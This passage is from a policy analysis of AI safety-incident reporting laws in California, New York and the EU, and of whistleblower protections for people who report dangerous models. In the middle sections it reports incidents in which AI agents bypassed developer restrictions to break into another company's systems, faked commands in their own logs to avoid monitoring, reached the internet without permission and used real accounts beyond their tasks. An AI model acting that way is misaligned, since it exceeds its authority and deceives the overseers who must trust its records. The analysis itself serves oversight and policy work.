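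A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commit a cyberattack or a crime such as theft without meaningful human oversight; or evade the control of its developer or user.

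A developer has 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident to report it to the California Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES). If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority, such as the police. The report needs only the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use. The developer may add later discoveries but does not have to. Members of the public can also file reports through a portal described on Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Cal OES must review reports from developers but can choose whether to review those from the public.

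Large developers must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set. The duty covers models that are used only internally, but it applies only if the company has made an assessment. Arnold and Llerena (2026) warn in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that a company has an incentive to skip or skimp on assessments if it must report only on those it carries out. SB 53 reduces this problem somewhat by requiring large developers to describe in their safety frameworks how they assess these risks, and to follow that description.

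The public will see little of what companies report. Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from California's public records law. From January 2027, Cal OES must produce a yearly report for the legislature and the governor, with the incidents anonymised and combined. Readers may learn how many incidents there were, but not which company had them. Lawmakers weakened the bill in its last weeks with amendments that took the internal-use assessments out of public disclosure and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million (California Legislature, *Senate Third Reading*, 2025).

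People outside the company will learn more from the system card. When a large developer releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and their results. It may redact them to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. If it does, it must describe and justify each redaction as far as it safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

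Under SB 53, only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, and only from large developers. Smaller frontier developers have the same duty to report incidents, but the law sets no fine for ignoring it. Outsiders also don't know how well the large developers comply. The San Francisco news site Mission Local reported that Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at a hearing in August that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

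### New York and Illinois

New York's RAISE Act copies California's thresholds and its definition of a critical safety incident but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version on March 27, 2026. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will be able to make rules, which could help resolve the ambiguities discussed below.

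The office, known as DIGIT, opened its portal on November 10 so that large developers could register before the law takes effect. Incident reports will also be exempt from New York's public records law (Bot Mutiny, *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters*, 2026). The maximum fines are $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones (Chip Dispatch, *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal*, 2026). A week after the portal opened, the state's attorney general announced a unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

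Illinois has passed a similar law, SB 315, which starts in 2027. Arnold and Llerena note that all three states define a critical safety incident identically, so any gap in California's definition also exists in the other two states' definitions.

### The European Union

The AI Act's safety duties apply to companies that offer a model in the EU trained with at least 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American threshold. The European AI Office can waive these duties. A code of practice sets out how to comply, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI signed its safety chapter. Meta did not sign it, so it has to show that it complies in other ways.

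Signatories report serious incidents to the AI Office, and Kodama and Chen list the deadlines by type of harm. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. It must send an update at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. These reports must explain the root cause, the chain of events and what the company did or recommends doing about it, which is far more than Californian officials are entitled to.

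The Commission gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026. It can fine a provider up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers*. The public is not guaranteed to see incident reports in Europe either.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
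|---|---|---|---|
| **In force** | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | Code expected of signatories since August 2025; enforcement since August 2026 |
| **Computing threshold** | More than 10^26 operations | More than 10^26 operations | At least 10^25 operations |
| **What the company must report** | Critical safety incident: three kinds require actual harm, the fourth requires deception of the developer and materially increased catastrophic risk | Same definition | Serious incident: disruption of infrastructure, cybersecurity breach, death, or serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment |
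| **Deadline** | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 2, 5, 10 or 15 days, depending on the harm |
| **Recipient** | Cal OES; in an emergency, a suitable authority | DIGIT, in the Department of Financial Services | European AI Office |
| **Maximum penalty** | $1 million per violation, large developers only | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

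### A dangerous capability that has harmed nobody

Suppose Ruth's company repeats her test and confirms that the model can help an untrained person past a difficult step in work on a dangerous virus, but nobody outside the company has used it for that. In California and New York this is not a critical safety incident, because no one has been hurt and the model has not deceived its developer. It is not a serious incident under the European code either, so none of the three requires an incident report.

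Governments may still learn of the result more slowly. In California, the company would have to publish a summary of its biological risk assessment when it releases the model. If it wrote there that testers had found no meaningful help, it could violate SB 53's ban on materially false or misleading statements. In Europe, signatories of the code give the AI Office a report on a model's risks when they put the model on the market. The quarterly summaries to Cal OES are less likely to include Ruth's result, because they cover risks from the company's own use of the model, and she is worried about what customers might do with it.

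The company could also dispute whether the result counts as a catastrophic risk. SB 53 excludes information that is already public "in a substantially similar form" from a source other than an AI model, and the company's lawyers might find the correct laboratory step in a published paper. Ruth could reply that the useful part was recognising which step was going wrong and correcting it for this user, which no paper does. SB 53's wording doesn't settle who is right.

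OpenAI has announced a finding of this kind without an incident forcing it to. In August 2026, it disclosed that an upcoming model, Astra, had crossed its "critical" threshold for cyberattacks, and that it had paused some internal work with the model until it had stronger security (Fortune, 2026). In September, the Midas Project complained that OpenAI had released Astra without the risk assessments it had promised to publish, including one on loss of control. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, explained why this might break SB 53. If the complaint is right, the violation would be the failure to publish an assessment, so a court would not have to decide whether anything had gone wrong with the model.

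### An agent inside another company's system

At the August hearing, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) testified that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report.

Arnold and Llerena had been less certain in July. They ruled out the three kinds of incident that require actual harm, since the break-in injured no one and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. That left deception of the developer, which has several conditions. The agents had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions, but nobody outside the company yet knew whether they had tried to hide it. The incident arguably met the condition about testing, because OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure hacking ability, not to provoke an attack on a real company. Arnold and Llerena thought the hardest condition to establish was that the incident demonstrated materially increased catastrophic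 risk. Almost any improvement in a model's abilities raises that risk a little, and the harm here fell far short of mass casualties.

METR's discovery that agents had faked commands in their own records, published 16 days after Snow testified, strengthened the case for a report. But OpenAI was not running the check the agents feared, so a lawyer could argue that the agents had subverted no real monitoring. The company could also argue that catastrophic risk had not materially increased. A Cal OES spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law does not aim to have AI companies report all their cybersecurity incidents. That is reasonable, but it does not address the evidence of deception.

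This uncertainty is a flaw in the definition. An incident report is meant to alert officials that there is something to investigate, but a company may need a full investigation to know whether its agents were deceptive. Arnold and Llerena would instead require reports of surprising events, signs of advanced ability in fields such as biology, and security failures, even if nobody has been harmed. They would also let officials demand details later, so the first report could be short.

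A faster deadline would have made little difference to the Hugging Face case. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in on July 20 and went public the next day. Counting from July 20, New York's deadline would have fallen on July 23 and California's on August 4. A duty to report would have mattered more for the German wiki, which outside researchers exposed before OpenAI did. Even a strict deadline does little if a company fails to notice an incident, because California's 15 days begin at discovery. Anthropic did not discover its January break-in until August.

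Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the Hugging Face incident. SB 1047 would also have required yearly outside audits, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 after OpenAI's leaders and others opposed it. OpenAI also opposed SB 53 but has since asked California to strengthen it, according to *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack* (Constantin, 2026).

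#### Is research exempt in Europe?

The European code seems to cover the break-in better, because a serious cybersecurity breach is reportable within five days even if nobody is hurt. The dispute is over whether the AI Act applies to the model. The Act's definition of a general-purpose AI model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities" before they go on the market. Some lawyers argue that this exempts internal testing, according to The Next Web's *EU investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over agent hacks* (2026). Such an exemption would help OpenAI, which never intended to release the model that did most of the damage.

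The case for a research exemption is weaker for the rest of the attack. Some of the attacking agents were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, and if OpenAI had already put that model on the European market, it was no longer only a research project. In guidelines that Kodama and Chen quote, the Commission also anticipates requesting information and access "throughout the entire model lifecycle" from companies that have not signed the code. That suggests the Commission thinks its interest begins before release. A broad exemption would also let a company avoid the reporting duty for its most dangerous model by keeping it for internal use.

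OpenAI did send the Commission a report about the wiki. It may have doubted that the exemption would protect it, or it may have been cautious, since a company can report an incident without accepting that it was required to.

### Governments that run their own tests

A government that tests models itself can find misbehaviour without waiting for a company to decide that it is reportable. On August 4, 2026, Britain's AISI disclosed that agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol had taken two unauthorised actions during its cybersecurity tests, using real accounts and services outside the test, although the tasks did not require this. A letter from 29 members of the US House of Representatives to OpenAI cites the disclosure and a separate incident at Irregular, a firm that tests models for OpenAI, in which models reached the internet after being told they had no access (Office of Rep. Casar, 2026).

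AISI can also find a dangerous capability before it causes harm, a case the incident laws do not cover. On December 1, AISI reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that both models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. The network had no active defenders, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than AISI intended. AISI still concluded that the result supported OpenAI's "critical" rating for both models.

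AISI ran the models with their safeguards off, which requires the developer's cooperation. Like METR, it therefore depends to some extent on companies, although as a public body it has less need to please them. Its August disclosure also shows that a government's tests can go wrong in the same way as a company's.

Information held by one government may not reach another. Arnold and Llerena note that the European AI Office could soon have information about American companies that would be useful to American officials. The AI Act lets the Commission share it with countries that have signed confidentiality agreements, but these must first be negotiated. They also criticise some state laws for limiting the sharing of internal-use assessments with other authorities, since the federal government is better placed to judge threats to national security.

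### Letters, subpoenas and investigations

In their letter of August 10, the House members asked OpenAI 23 questions, many with several parts, and requested the logs of the Hugging Face attack. They wanted to know how often models had reached the internet without permission, whether anyone had disconnected monitoring systems in earlier tests, and how many such events OpenAI had disclosed to any government.

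OpenAI replied on August 31, a week after the deadline. Two days later, Representative Greg Casar called the answer insufficient. OpenAI had mostly referred the members to public material, including its conference talk, its blog post and METR's report. Casar (2026) lists nine unanswered questions, including whether OpenAI had told law enforcement or any government agency about the incident (its response named none) and how many earlier escapes there had been. In a footnote, OpenAI had acknowledged "earlier training and evaluation activities in May and June 2026" without describing or counting them. Two days after Casar's letter, Reuters published its story about the activity on the German wiki, which also took place in May and June.

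Blumenthal asked for more information on September 9, including a list of every escape by OpenAI's agents and the date the company informed its Safety and Security Committee. Companies are not legally required to answer letters from individual members of Congress, but such letters can show the public which questions a company has avoided.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has stronger tools. In October 2026 it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible breaches of consumer protection law. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the agency wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, and people at other AI companies received similar demands, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding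 AI safety probe* (2026). The FTC is using its general power over unfair or deceptive practices, so it can investigate whether a company misled its customers about safety without showing that an event met any definition of a critical safety incident. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, is also investigating the Hugging Face hack.

The Next Web reported that by mid-October the European Commission had asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they test and contain their models. On December 4, Reuters relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as early as that month. An investigation might finally test the research exemption.

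### Bills to put government evaluators inside companies

Several lawmakers want officials to see the evidence before an incident. The SAFE AI Act, the federal proposal closest to embedded evaluation, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. As of December 4, it was a discussion draft with one Republican backer. Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

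Two other proposals would give the government some control over AI models without stationing its staff at the companies. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before the release of an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models, but would not set binding federal safety standards. Blumenthal says his own bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would make independent auditing mandatory. Congress has passed none of these bills.

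California may move sooner. In December, on the first day of the new legislative session, lawmakers introduced a bill that would embed state evaluators at large AI developers (Focal News, *California Lawmakers Open Session with Sweeping AI Safety Bills*, 2026). Governor Newsom and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra both support new rules.

A federal law could block state reporting rules. The bipartisan Great American AI Act, still only a discussion draft, would override state laws for three years if they specifically regulate the development of AI models, according to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026). Congress could avoid leaving a gap by creating a federal reporting duty at the same time. Under California's SB 53, Cal OES can already accept compliance with a federal reporting rule in place of the state's own if the federal rule is at least as strict.

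## When does the law protect someone who reports a danger?

No incident law requires Ruth's company to report her result, so officials may not hear of it before the release unless she tells them. If she does and the company fires her, her legal protection depends more on whether somebody has broken a law than on how dangerous the model is. Most American whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, and selling a model that helps with dangerous virus work may be legal.

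*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) describes a similar case, in which a hypothetical company learns from a routine test that its new model can, with some coaxing, plan cyberattacks that would cripple infrastructure and cause tens of millions of dollars in damage. The company adds safeguards that its own staff think are easy to get around, misrepresents the results in public and releases the model. If a disaster followed, a resourceful prosecutor might find a charge that fits. But an employee who confidentially took the results to a government agency before any disaster might have no legal claim if the company fired her for it. Laws often lag behind new technology. The music-sharing service Napster opened in 1999, and American courts were still deciding in 2005 which of its successors were legal.

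### Reporting a broken law in California

Most large American developers have their headquarters in California, so the law most likely to matter to their staff is section 1102.5 of the state's Labor Code. It forbids employers to retaliate against employees for reporting what they have reasonable cause to believe is a violation of any federal, state or local law or regulation. Employees may report to a government or law enforcement agency, a superior, or a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. The section also bans company policies that prevent such reports. It applies to every industry, which may be why people who write about AI overlook it. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections Comments* (2025) pointed out that a draft report by the governor's working group on frontier AI had left it out.

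Section 1102.5 protects Ruth if she reasonably believes that the company is breaking its safety framework, because SB 53 makes that illegal for a large developer. She is protected even if she turns out to be wrong. The section doesn't protect her if all she knows is that the model is dangerous.

Ruth's employer might argue that finding faults is her job, so her report wasn't whistleblowing. In *AI Whistleblowing Law*, Ganz and Koch (2026) warn that American states treat such "duty speech" inconsistently. That argument would fail in California, where section 1102.5 expressly covers reports that are part of an employee's duties.

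Some states go further than section 1102.5. New York protects contractors as well as employees, and it covers reports of a substantial and specific danger to public health or safety even if only one person is at risk. Illinois has a similar standard, and an employee there needs only a good-faith belief that the danger exists. A tester in Chicago could therefore have better protection for reporting a lawful but dangerous release than a tester in San Francisco had before 2026.

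### What SB 53 adds

Since January 2026, SB 53 has protected some California employees who report a danger, even if nobody has broken a law. It protects only "covered employees", whom the text on FindLaw describes as those "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Ruth very probably qualifies, but an engineer who hears about her result over lunch probably doesn't. He could still report a breach of SB 53 itself under section 1102.5.

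It is unclear exactly which employees the law protects. For whistleblower protection, the Labor Code counts the theft of a model's weights as a critical safety incident even if it only causes a loss of property, whereas the rules on company incident reports require death or injury. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that anyone working on information security might therefore qualify. On a narrow reading, only staff who deal with catastrophic risks would. A court may have to decide, so an employee may have to choose whether to report a danger before knowing if they are protected.

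To be protected, a covered employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety, resulting from a catastrophic risk. The threshold is again more than 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage in one incident. Ruth, a biologist, cannot tell from her transcripts whether an attack would injure 40 people or 4,000. LawAI fears that potential whistleblowers will stay silent because it is so hard to work out whether a risk meets the threshold. It also notes that a model that threatened hundreds of lives through separate events might not qualify.

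The kind of harm matters too. SB 53 excludes cyberattacks directed by a human, regardless of their size. Bullock and Arnold's hypothetical employee could therefore lack protection, because a person would be directing the attacks and also because tens of millions of dollars in damage is far below the threshold. The Institute for Law & AI made the same objection to an earlier draft, using the example of a model that gives excellent advice on conventional explosives. Ruth has a stronger claim to protection because SB 53 does cover expert-level help with a biological weapon.

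#### Whom she may tell

Ruth may report the danger to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority, a person with authority over her, or another covered employee who has authority to investigate. She doesn't have to start inside the company. SB 53 does not define "federal authority", and LawAI doubts that it includes members of Congress. Cal OES is not on the list, even though it receives the companies' incident reports. She can report to Cal OES only if she suspects a violation of law, which section 1102.5 lets her report to any government agency.

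Ruth can use the whistleblower hotline that the Attorney General already runs. *SB 53* exempts covered employees' reports from public records requests, but it doesn't require the office to keep her name confidential or to accept anonymous reports. The Attorney General also has no clear mandate to act if the company has broken no law. Even if Ruth does everything correctly and keeps her job, the model could still go on sale.

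#### The anonymous channel

Section 1107.1 of the Labor Code, as reproduced by FindLaw, requires every large developer to provide a reasonable internal process through which covered employees can report anonymously. The company must update the reporter monthly on its investigation and any action taken. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except those accused in the report.

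The monthly update goes beyond OpenAI's general procedure for AI safety concerns, which has no deadline. The quarterly rule prevents Compliance from keeping a qualifying report from the directors indefinitely. But for Ruth, both could come after the release.

Under SB 53, an employee needs only good faith to use the anonymous reporting channel, but she needs reasonable cause to sue for retaliation. An employee with an honest but poorly supported suspicion could report it properly, lose her anonymity and have no claim under SB 53. The law does not explicitly stop a company from trying to find out who made a report.

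### What federal law offers now

No general federal statute protects private-sector employees who report a danger. The Whistleblower Protection Act covers reports of dangers to public health and safety, but only by federal employees. Other laws protect workers in particular industries, often for historical reasons. For example, federal law protects a railway worker who reports a hazardous safety condition, but not a biologist who reports a hazardous AI model.

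Two federal rules can nonetheless help Ruth. One is the SEC's Rule 21F-17, which forbids anyone to impede a person from communicating with the agency about a possible violation of securities law, including through a confidentiality agreement. The SEC can act against a contract that might discourage reports, without having to show that the contract silenced anyone. The rule helps Ruth only if her finding relates to investors. If her company has told investors that its tests found no serious biological risk, she could report that statement to the SEC. According to Bullock and Arnold, the SEC awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers between the start of its programme in 2012 and mid-2025. California offers no comparable reward for a report about AI.

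The other is the Defend Trade Secrets Act, which since 2016 has given individuals immunity from civil and criminal liability for disclosing a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official or to a lawyer. The disclosure must be "solely for the purpose of reporting or investigating a suspected violation of law". The immunity covers contractors and former employees as well as current staff, but it doesn't stop a company from dismissing the person. It also has the gap this section began with. If Ruth gives the Attorney General trade secrets to show that a lawful release is dangerous, SB 53 protects her from retaliation, but the federal immunity may not apply. A lawyer would probably advise her to name in the report any law she suspects the company of breaking.

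### The proposed AI Whistleblower Protection Act

Senator Chuck Grassley, a Republican, introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act (S.1792) in May 2025 with senators from both parties. Representatives Ted Lieu and Jay Obernolte introduced the House version, H.R.3460. The bill would protect reports about violations of federal law connected with AI, security weaknesses that could let a foreign country steal a model, and "substantial and specific" dangers from AI to public safety, public health or national security. Ruth wouldn't have to estimate whether more than 50 people might die. She could report to a supervisor, a regulator, the US Attorney General or any member of Congress.

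Courts have applied the standard for decades under the act for federal employees. But the new bill also requires a report about a danger to concern the company's failure to "appropriately respond" to it. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, want Congress to delete those words. Suppose Ruth's company adds a filter that catches half of her prompts. It could argue in court that it had responded appropriately and that she therefore had no protection, even though she was complaining that the filter was inadequate. The requirement may be meant to discourage reports about problems that a company is already fixing. That's a reasonable aim, but an unnecessary report to an official does little harm, and an employee can't easily predict what a judge will consider appropriate.

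The bill is not law. Legisletter's *S. 1792*, a summary updated in June 2026, lists no action since the Senate referred the bill to the committee on health, education, labor and pensions on the day it was introduced. *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, from the office of Senator Chuck Grassley, announced a letter to the committee from 22 groups that support the bill. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons offered nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress almost always passes. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, considered this the proposal's best chance of a vote, but two months after the senators offered the amendment, they were still urging Congress to improve it. The draft Great American AI Act also has whistleblower provisions.

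### The European Union

The EU's Whistleblower Directive, adopted in 2019, protects people who report breaches of EU law that they learn about through their work. Since August 2, 2026, it has applied to breaches of the AI Act. Protection under the Directive also depends on a breach, but a dangerous release is more likely to break the law in Europe than in America. The AI Act requires providers of the most capable models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm, so a company that ignored a result like Ruth's could be breaking the Act even if no one had been hurt.

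The Directive protects many people whom SB 53 leaves out, including contractors, former workers, job applicants, volunteers, and people who help someone else make a report. They can report inside the company or go straight to an authority. Ganz and Koch give the Directive's deadlines as seven days to acknowledge a report and three months to give substantive feedback.

It can also protect someone who goes public. The person must either have reported to an authority that didn't take appropriate action in time, or have reasonable grounds to believe that going public is justified, for example because the danger is imminent or the authority is likely to conceal evidence. A tester in Paris with nine days until a release might be able to show imminent danger, but she would have to persuade a French court of it afterwards.

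In November 2025, the European AI Office opened an online tool for reporting breaches of the AI Act, more than eight months before the Directive began to cover those breaches. People with a professional connection to a model's provider can use it anonymously, and the office can ask them questions without learning who they are. Karl Koch of AIWI, who advised the office on the tool's development, describes it as the first reporting channel in the world to specialise in AI.

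Ruth could also send her result to the AI Office, since her company offers the model in Europe, but it's unclear whether any law would protect her job. The Directive works through the national laws of the member states, and a court in California has little reason to apply French or Irish employment law to a Californian contract. The AI Office is also not a "federal authority" under SB 53. An employee in Dublin with the same evidence would be in a much stronger position.

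### One finding, four people

Suppose four people know of Ruth's result. Each reasonably believes that the model poses a catastrophic risk and that the company, a large developer in California, is violating its framework. The table shows how California law and the two federal rules apply to each person.

| Who reports | To a manager at the company | To a regulator | To an outside evaluator | To a journalist |
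|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Employed red-teamer** | Protection from retaliation | Protection for telling the Attorney General or a federal authority about the danger, or any government agency about the breach | None, unless the company permits the conversation | No express protection |
| **Contractor** | None, unless a court treats the contractor as an employee | The same doubt about retaliation; immunity for trade secrets if the report is confidential and concerns the breach | None | None |
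| **Embedded evaluator** | None against the AI company | None against the AI company; the same trade-secret immunity | The agreement with the AI company decides what the evaluator may share | None |
| **Former employee** | Can sue over a dismissal for an earlier report; position unclear for a report made after leaving | The same, plus trade-secret immunity | None | None |

Early drafts of SB 53 covered contractors and board members, according to San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, but the last amendments left contractors out. Tracy Rosenberg of the campaign group Oakland Privacy, which had supported an early draft partly because of that broader coverage, was disappointed with the final text. A contractor who works full-time for one company for years might persuade a court to treat her as an employee, but that would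 be much harder for a specialist like David Relman, who was hired to test one chatbot.

If Omar, the embedded evaluator, works for a research organisation rather than OpenAI, OpenAI can't dismiss him, but it can end his access or decline to work with his employer again. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would count that as retaliation against him. Transformer's *SB 53 protects whistleblowers in AI* argues that outside evaluators are best placed to oversee models because they don't face the same conflicting incentives as staff. That overstates their independence, since METR has said a lot about its need for companies' goodwill, but this need is itself a good reason to protect them.

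Congress has dealt with a similar problem before. It passed a law protecting people who report fraud at listed companies, but the Labor Department read the law so narrowly that it dismissed more than 1,000 of the first 1,600 cases, many because the complainant worked for a subsidiary. Congress amended the law to include subsidiaries, and in 2014 the Supreme Court held that it also protected employees of a listed company's contractors. Gitau and colleagues propose that the AI bill should similarly protect anyone to whom a company has given access to a non-public model under a written agreement. This would cover evaluators who work unpaid, as METR generally does.

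The next table compares the federal bill as introduced with the EU Directive, for someone whose work falls under a member state's law.

| | AI Whistleblower Protection Act, if Congress passes it | EU Whistleblower Directive |
|---|---|---|
| **Employed red-teamer** | Yes | Yes |
| **Contractor** | Yes, if an independent contractor | Yes, including people who work for subcontractors |
| **Embedded evaluator** | Not against the AI company | Probably, if the evaluator's organisation counts as a contractor or supplier; less clear if it works unpaid |
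| **Former employee** | Yes | Yes |
| **Telling another outside evaluator** | No | Not in itself |
| **Telling a journalist** | No | Only under the conditions for going public |

Ruth cannot safely assume in either case that an outside evaluator is a lawful recipient, because the laws mostly list superiors and public officials, and METR does not belong to either group. Many people would still consider an evaluator the most responsible choice, since it understands the result and already has a duty of confidentiality.

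### What can a dismissed employee get?

Suppose Ruth reports to the Attorney General and the company dismisses her three weeks later for poor performance. To win under SB 53, she must show that her report more likely than not contributed to the dismissal. An email from her manager complaining about the report would help. The company then has to prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a considerably higher standard, that it would have dismissed her anyway for legitimate reasons. Another Californian law, SB 497, covers reports of lawbreaking under section 1102.5. Under it, a punishment within 90 days of the report is presumed to be retaliation unless the employer can rebut the presumption. In the EU, an employee who loses her job after reporting a breach gets a similar presumption, without the 90-day limit.

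She could seek compensation, legal fees and an order giving her the job back. The state can also impose a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation. Large developers have at least $500 million in annual revenue, so a $10,000 penalty is at most 0.002% of a year's revenue and is unlikely to deter one on its own.

Ruth could get a court order fairly soon. Under section 1107.1, a judge must grant appropriate temporary relief if there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred, and an appeal does not suspend the order. The judge must also consider whether the dismissal would deter Ruth's colleagues from using their own rights. This may be the most useful remedy in SB 53, since a lawsuit takes far longer than an AI company's release schedule.

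A full case can take years. SB 53 has been in force for less than a year, so there is no useful average for how long claims under it take. Dunya News' *Musk's xAI accused of illegally firing engineer who raised safety concerns* (2026) reported that the engineer Devin Kim sued xAI in a California state court in June 2026, alleging that the company had fired him after he tried to put guardrails on its chatbot Grok. Kim will probably wait a long time for an outcome.

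Claims also have deadlines. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* criticises SB 53 for lacking a time limit and a proper set of remedies. The criticism of the remedies goes too far, because section 1107.1 provides for injunctions and legal fees and the rest of the Labor Code still applies. The criticism about the time limit is fair, since an employee has to look for it elsewhere in Californian law. She generally has one year to file a complaint with the state's Labor Commissioner. The federal bill would allow six years from the retaliation, or three from the discovery of the important facts if that is later, up to a maximum of ten.

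#### How much would the money be worth?

The federal bill would give an employee who wins her case her job back, double her lost pay with interest, and compensation that includes the cost of the case. Gitau and colleagues cite self-reported figures that put median pay for an Anthropic engineer at about $557,000 a year. Equity, meaning shares or similar rights, makes up 44% to 57% of that. If a court counted only the cash, double pay for one year would come to between about $480,000 and $620,000, roughly the engineer's total pay for the year. That is less generous when compared with equity from earlier years, which can be worth several times a salary.

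Courts have sometimes compensated dismissed employees for lost shares, but have also called such losses speculative. In a recent case, Shah v. Skillz, the court held that stock options were not wages. Gitau and colleagues recommend that the bill mention equity explicitly, which would remove uncertainty. Sayidali and colleagues think one sentence would be enough.

Money may also be of limited use to an employee whose work visa depends on her employer. The federal bill does not mention immigration status, so she could have to leave the country before she wins a retaliation case. Gitau and colleagues propose letting such employees stay and work in the United States while their complaints are pending.

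#### Can an NDA or an arbitration clause defeat her claim?

An NDA shouldn't stop a covered employee from making a protected report, because SB 53 forbids developers to enter into contracts that would prevent one. An earlier draft of the law mentioned only rules, regulations and policies. The Institute for Law & AI criticised that wording because it might not have covered individual agreements.

An NDA is more of a threat to a contractor or an evaluator. A court might refuse to enforce it against someone who had warned the authorities about a real danger, since American judges sometimes set aside contracts that conflict with public policy. But the outcome depends heavily on the judge and the facts, and few people want to be the test case. The clearest protections for contractors and evaluators are the SEC's rule and the trade-secret immunity, and each covers only certain reports. An unenforceable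 agreement can still keep people quiet if they believe it binds them, so Gitau and colleagues want the federal bill to ban contracts that discourage protected reports, as the SEC does, and not merely make them unenforceable.

An arbitration clause requires an employee to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The rules for covered employees in section 1107.1 do not mention such clauses, and US federal law generally lets employers enforce them. Ruth would keep her rights under SB 53, but she might have to argue for them in private, where neither her colleagues nor the public would learn what the company had done. The federal bill would stop companies from enforcing arbitration clauses that employees signed before the dispute arose. The EU Directive already prohibits arbitration clauses from limiting a whistleblower's rights.

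### Should a broken company promise count?

One of SB 53's most practical features is that it lets employees report a breach of the company's own safety framework. Ruth can't calculate how many people a virus would kill, but she can read that the company promised to test certain safeguards before any release, and she knows it hasn't tested them. She may be one of very few people who could know this, and without employees like her, the state would struggle to enforce the promise.

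If a company promises a review every six months and completes one a week late, an employee who reports this has the same legal protection as Ruth. The company could object that such a breach endangers nobody, but protecting the occasional trivial report seems to do little harm, because the authority receiving it can put it aside.

A more serious objection is that companies write these promises themselves. If a detailed commitment gives employees more to report, a cautious legal department will prefer a vague one. Staff at the company with the weakest framework would then have the least protection, although they may need it most. That is a reason to protect reports of danger as well, so that an employee's rights don't depend entirely on what her employer chose to promise.

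The federal bill would protect reports of danger, but the only legal violations it covers are violations of federal law, so a breach of a framework under SB 53 would not count by itself. Gitau and colleagues would add violations of state AI laws and let employees report them to state officials. Congress could also cover some broken promises through consumer protection law. In October 2026, three members of the House introduced a bill to protect people who disclose wrongdoing at companies under the Federal Trade Commission's jurisdiction (Office of Congresswoman Jan Schakowsky, *Schakowsky, Trahan, Kean Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Protect FTC Whistleblowers*, 2026). That bill might cover a safety promise that a company made to customers and knowingly broke, but probably not a promise in an internal document.

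### How can the law protect reports without exposing secrets?

A law that protected every disclosure about advanced models would invite abuse. A competitor could hire an employee who knew how a model worked, and the employee could claim that sharing this knowledge was whistleblowing. The Institute for Law & AI suggests protecting employees who report any substantial and specific danger, but only if they report it to a designated government office that can store the information securely. This suits a case like Ruth's well, because it would also keep the virus and the prompts away from people who might use them.

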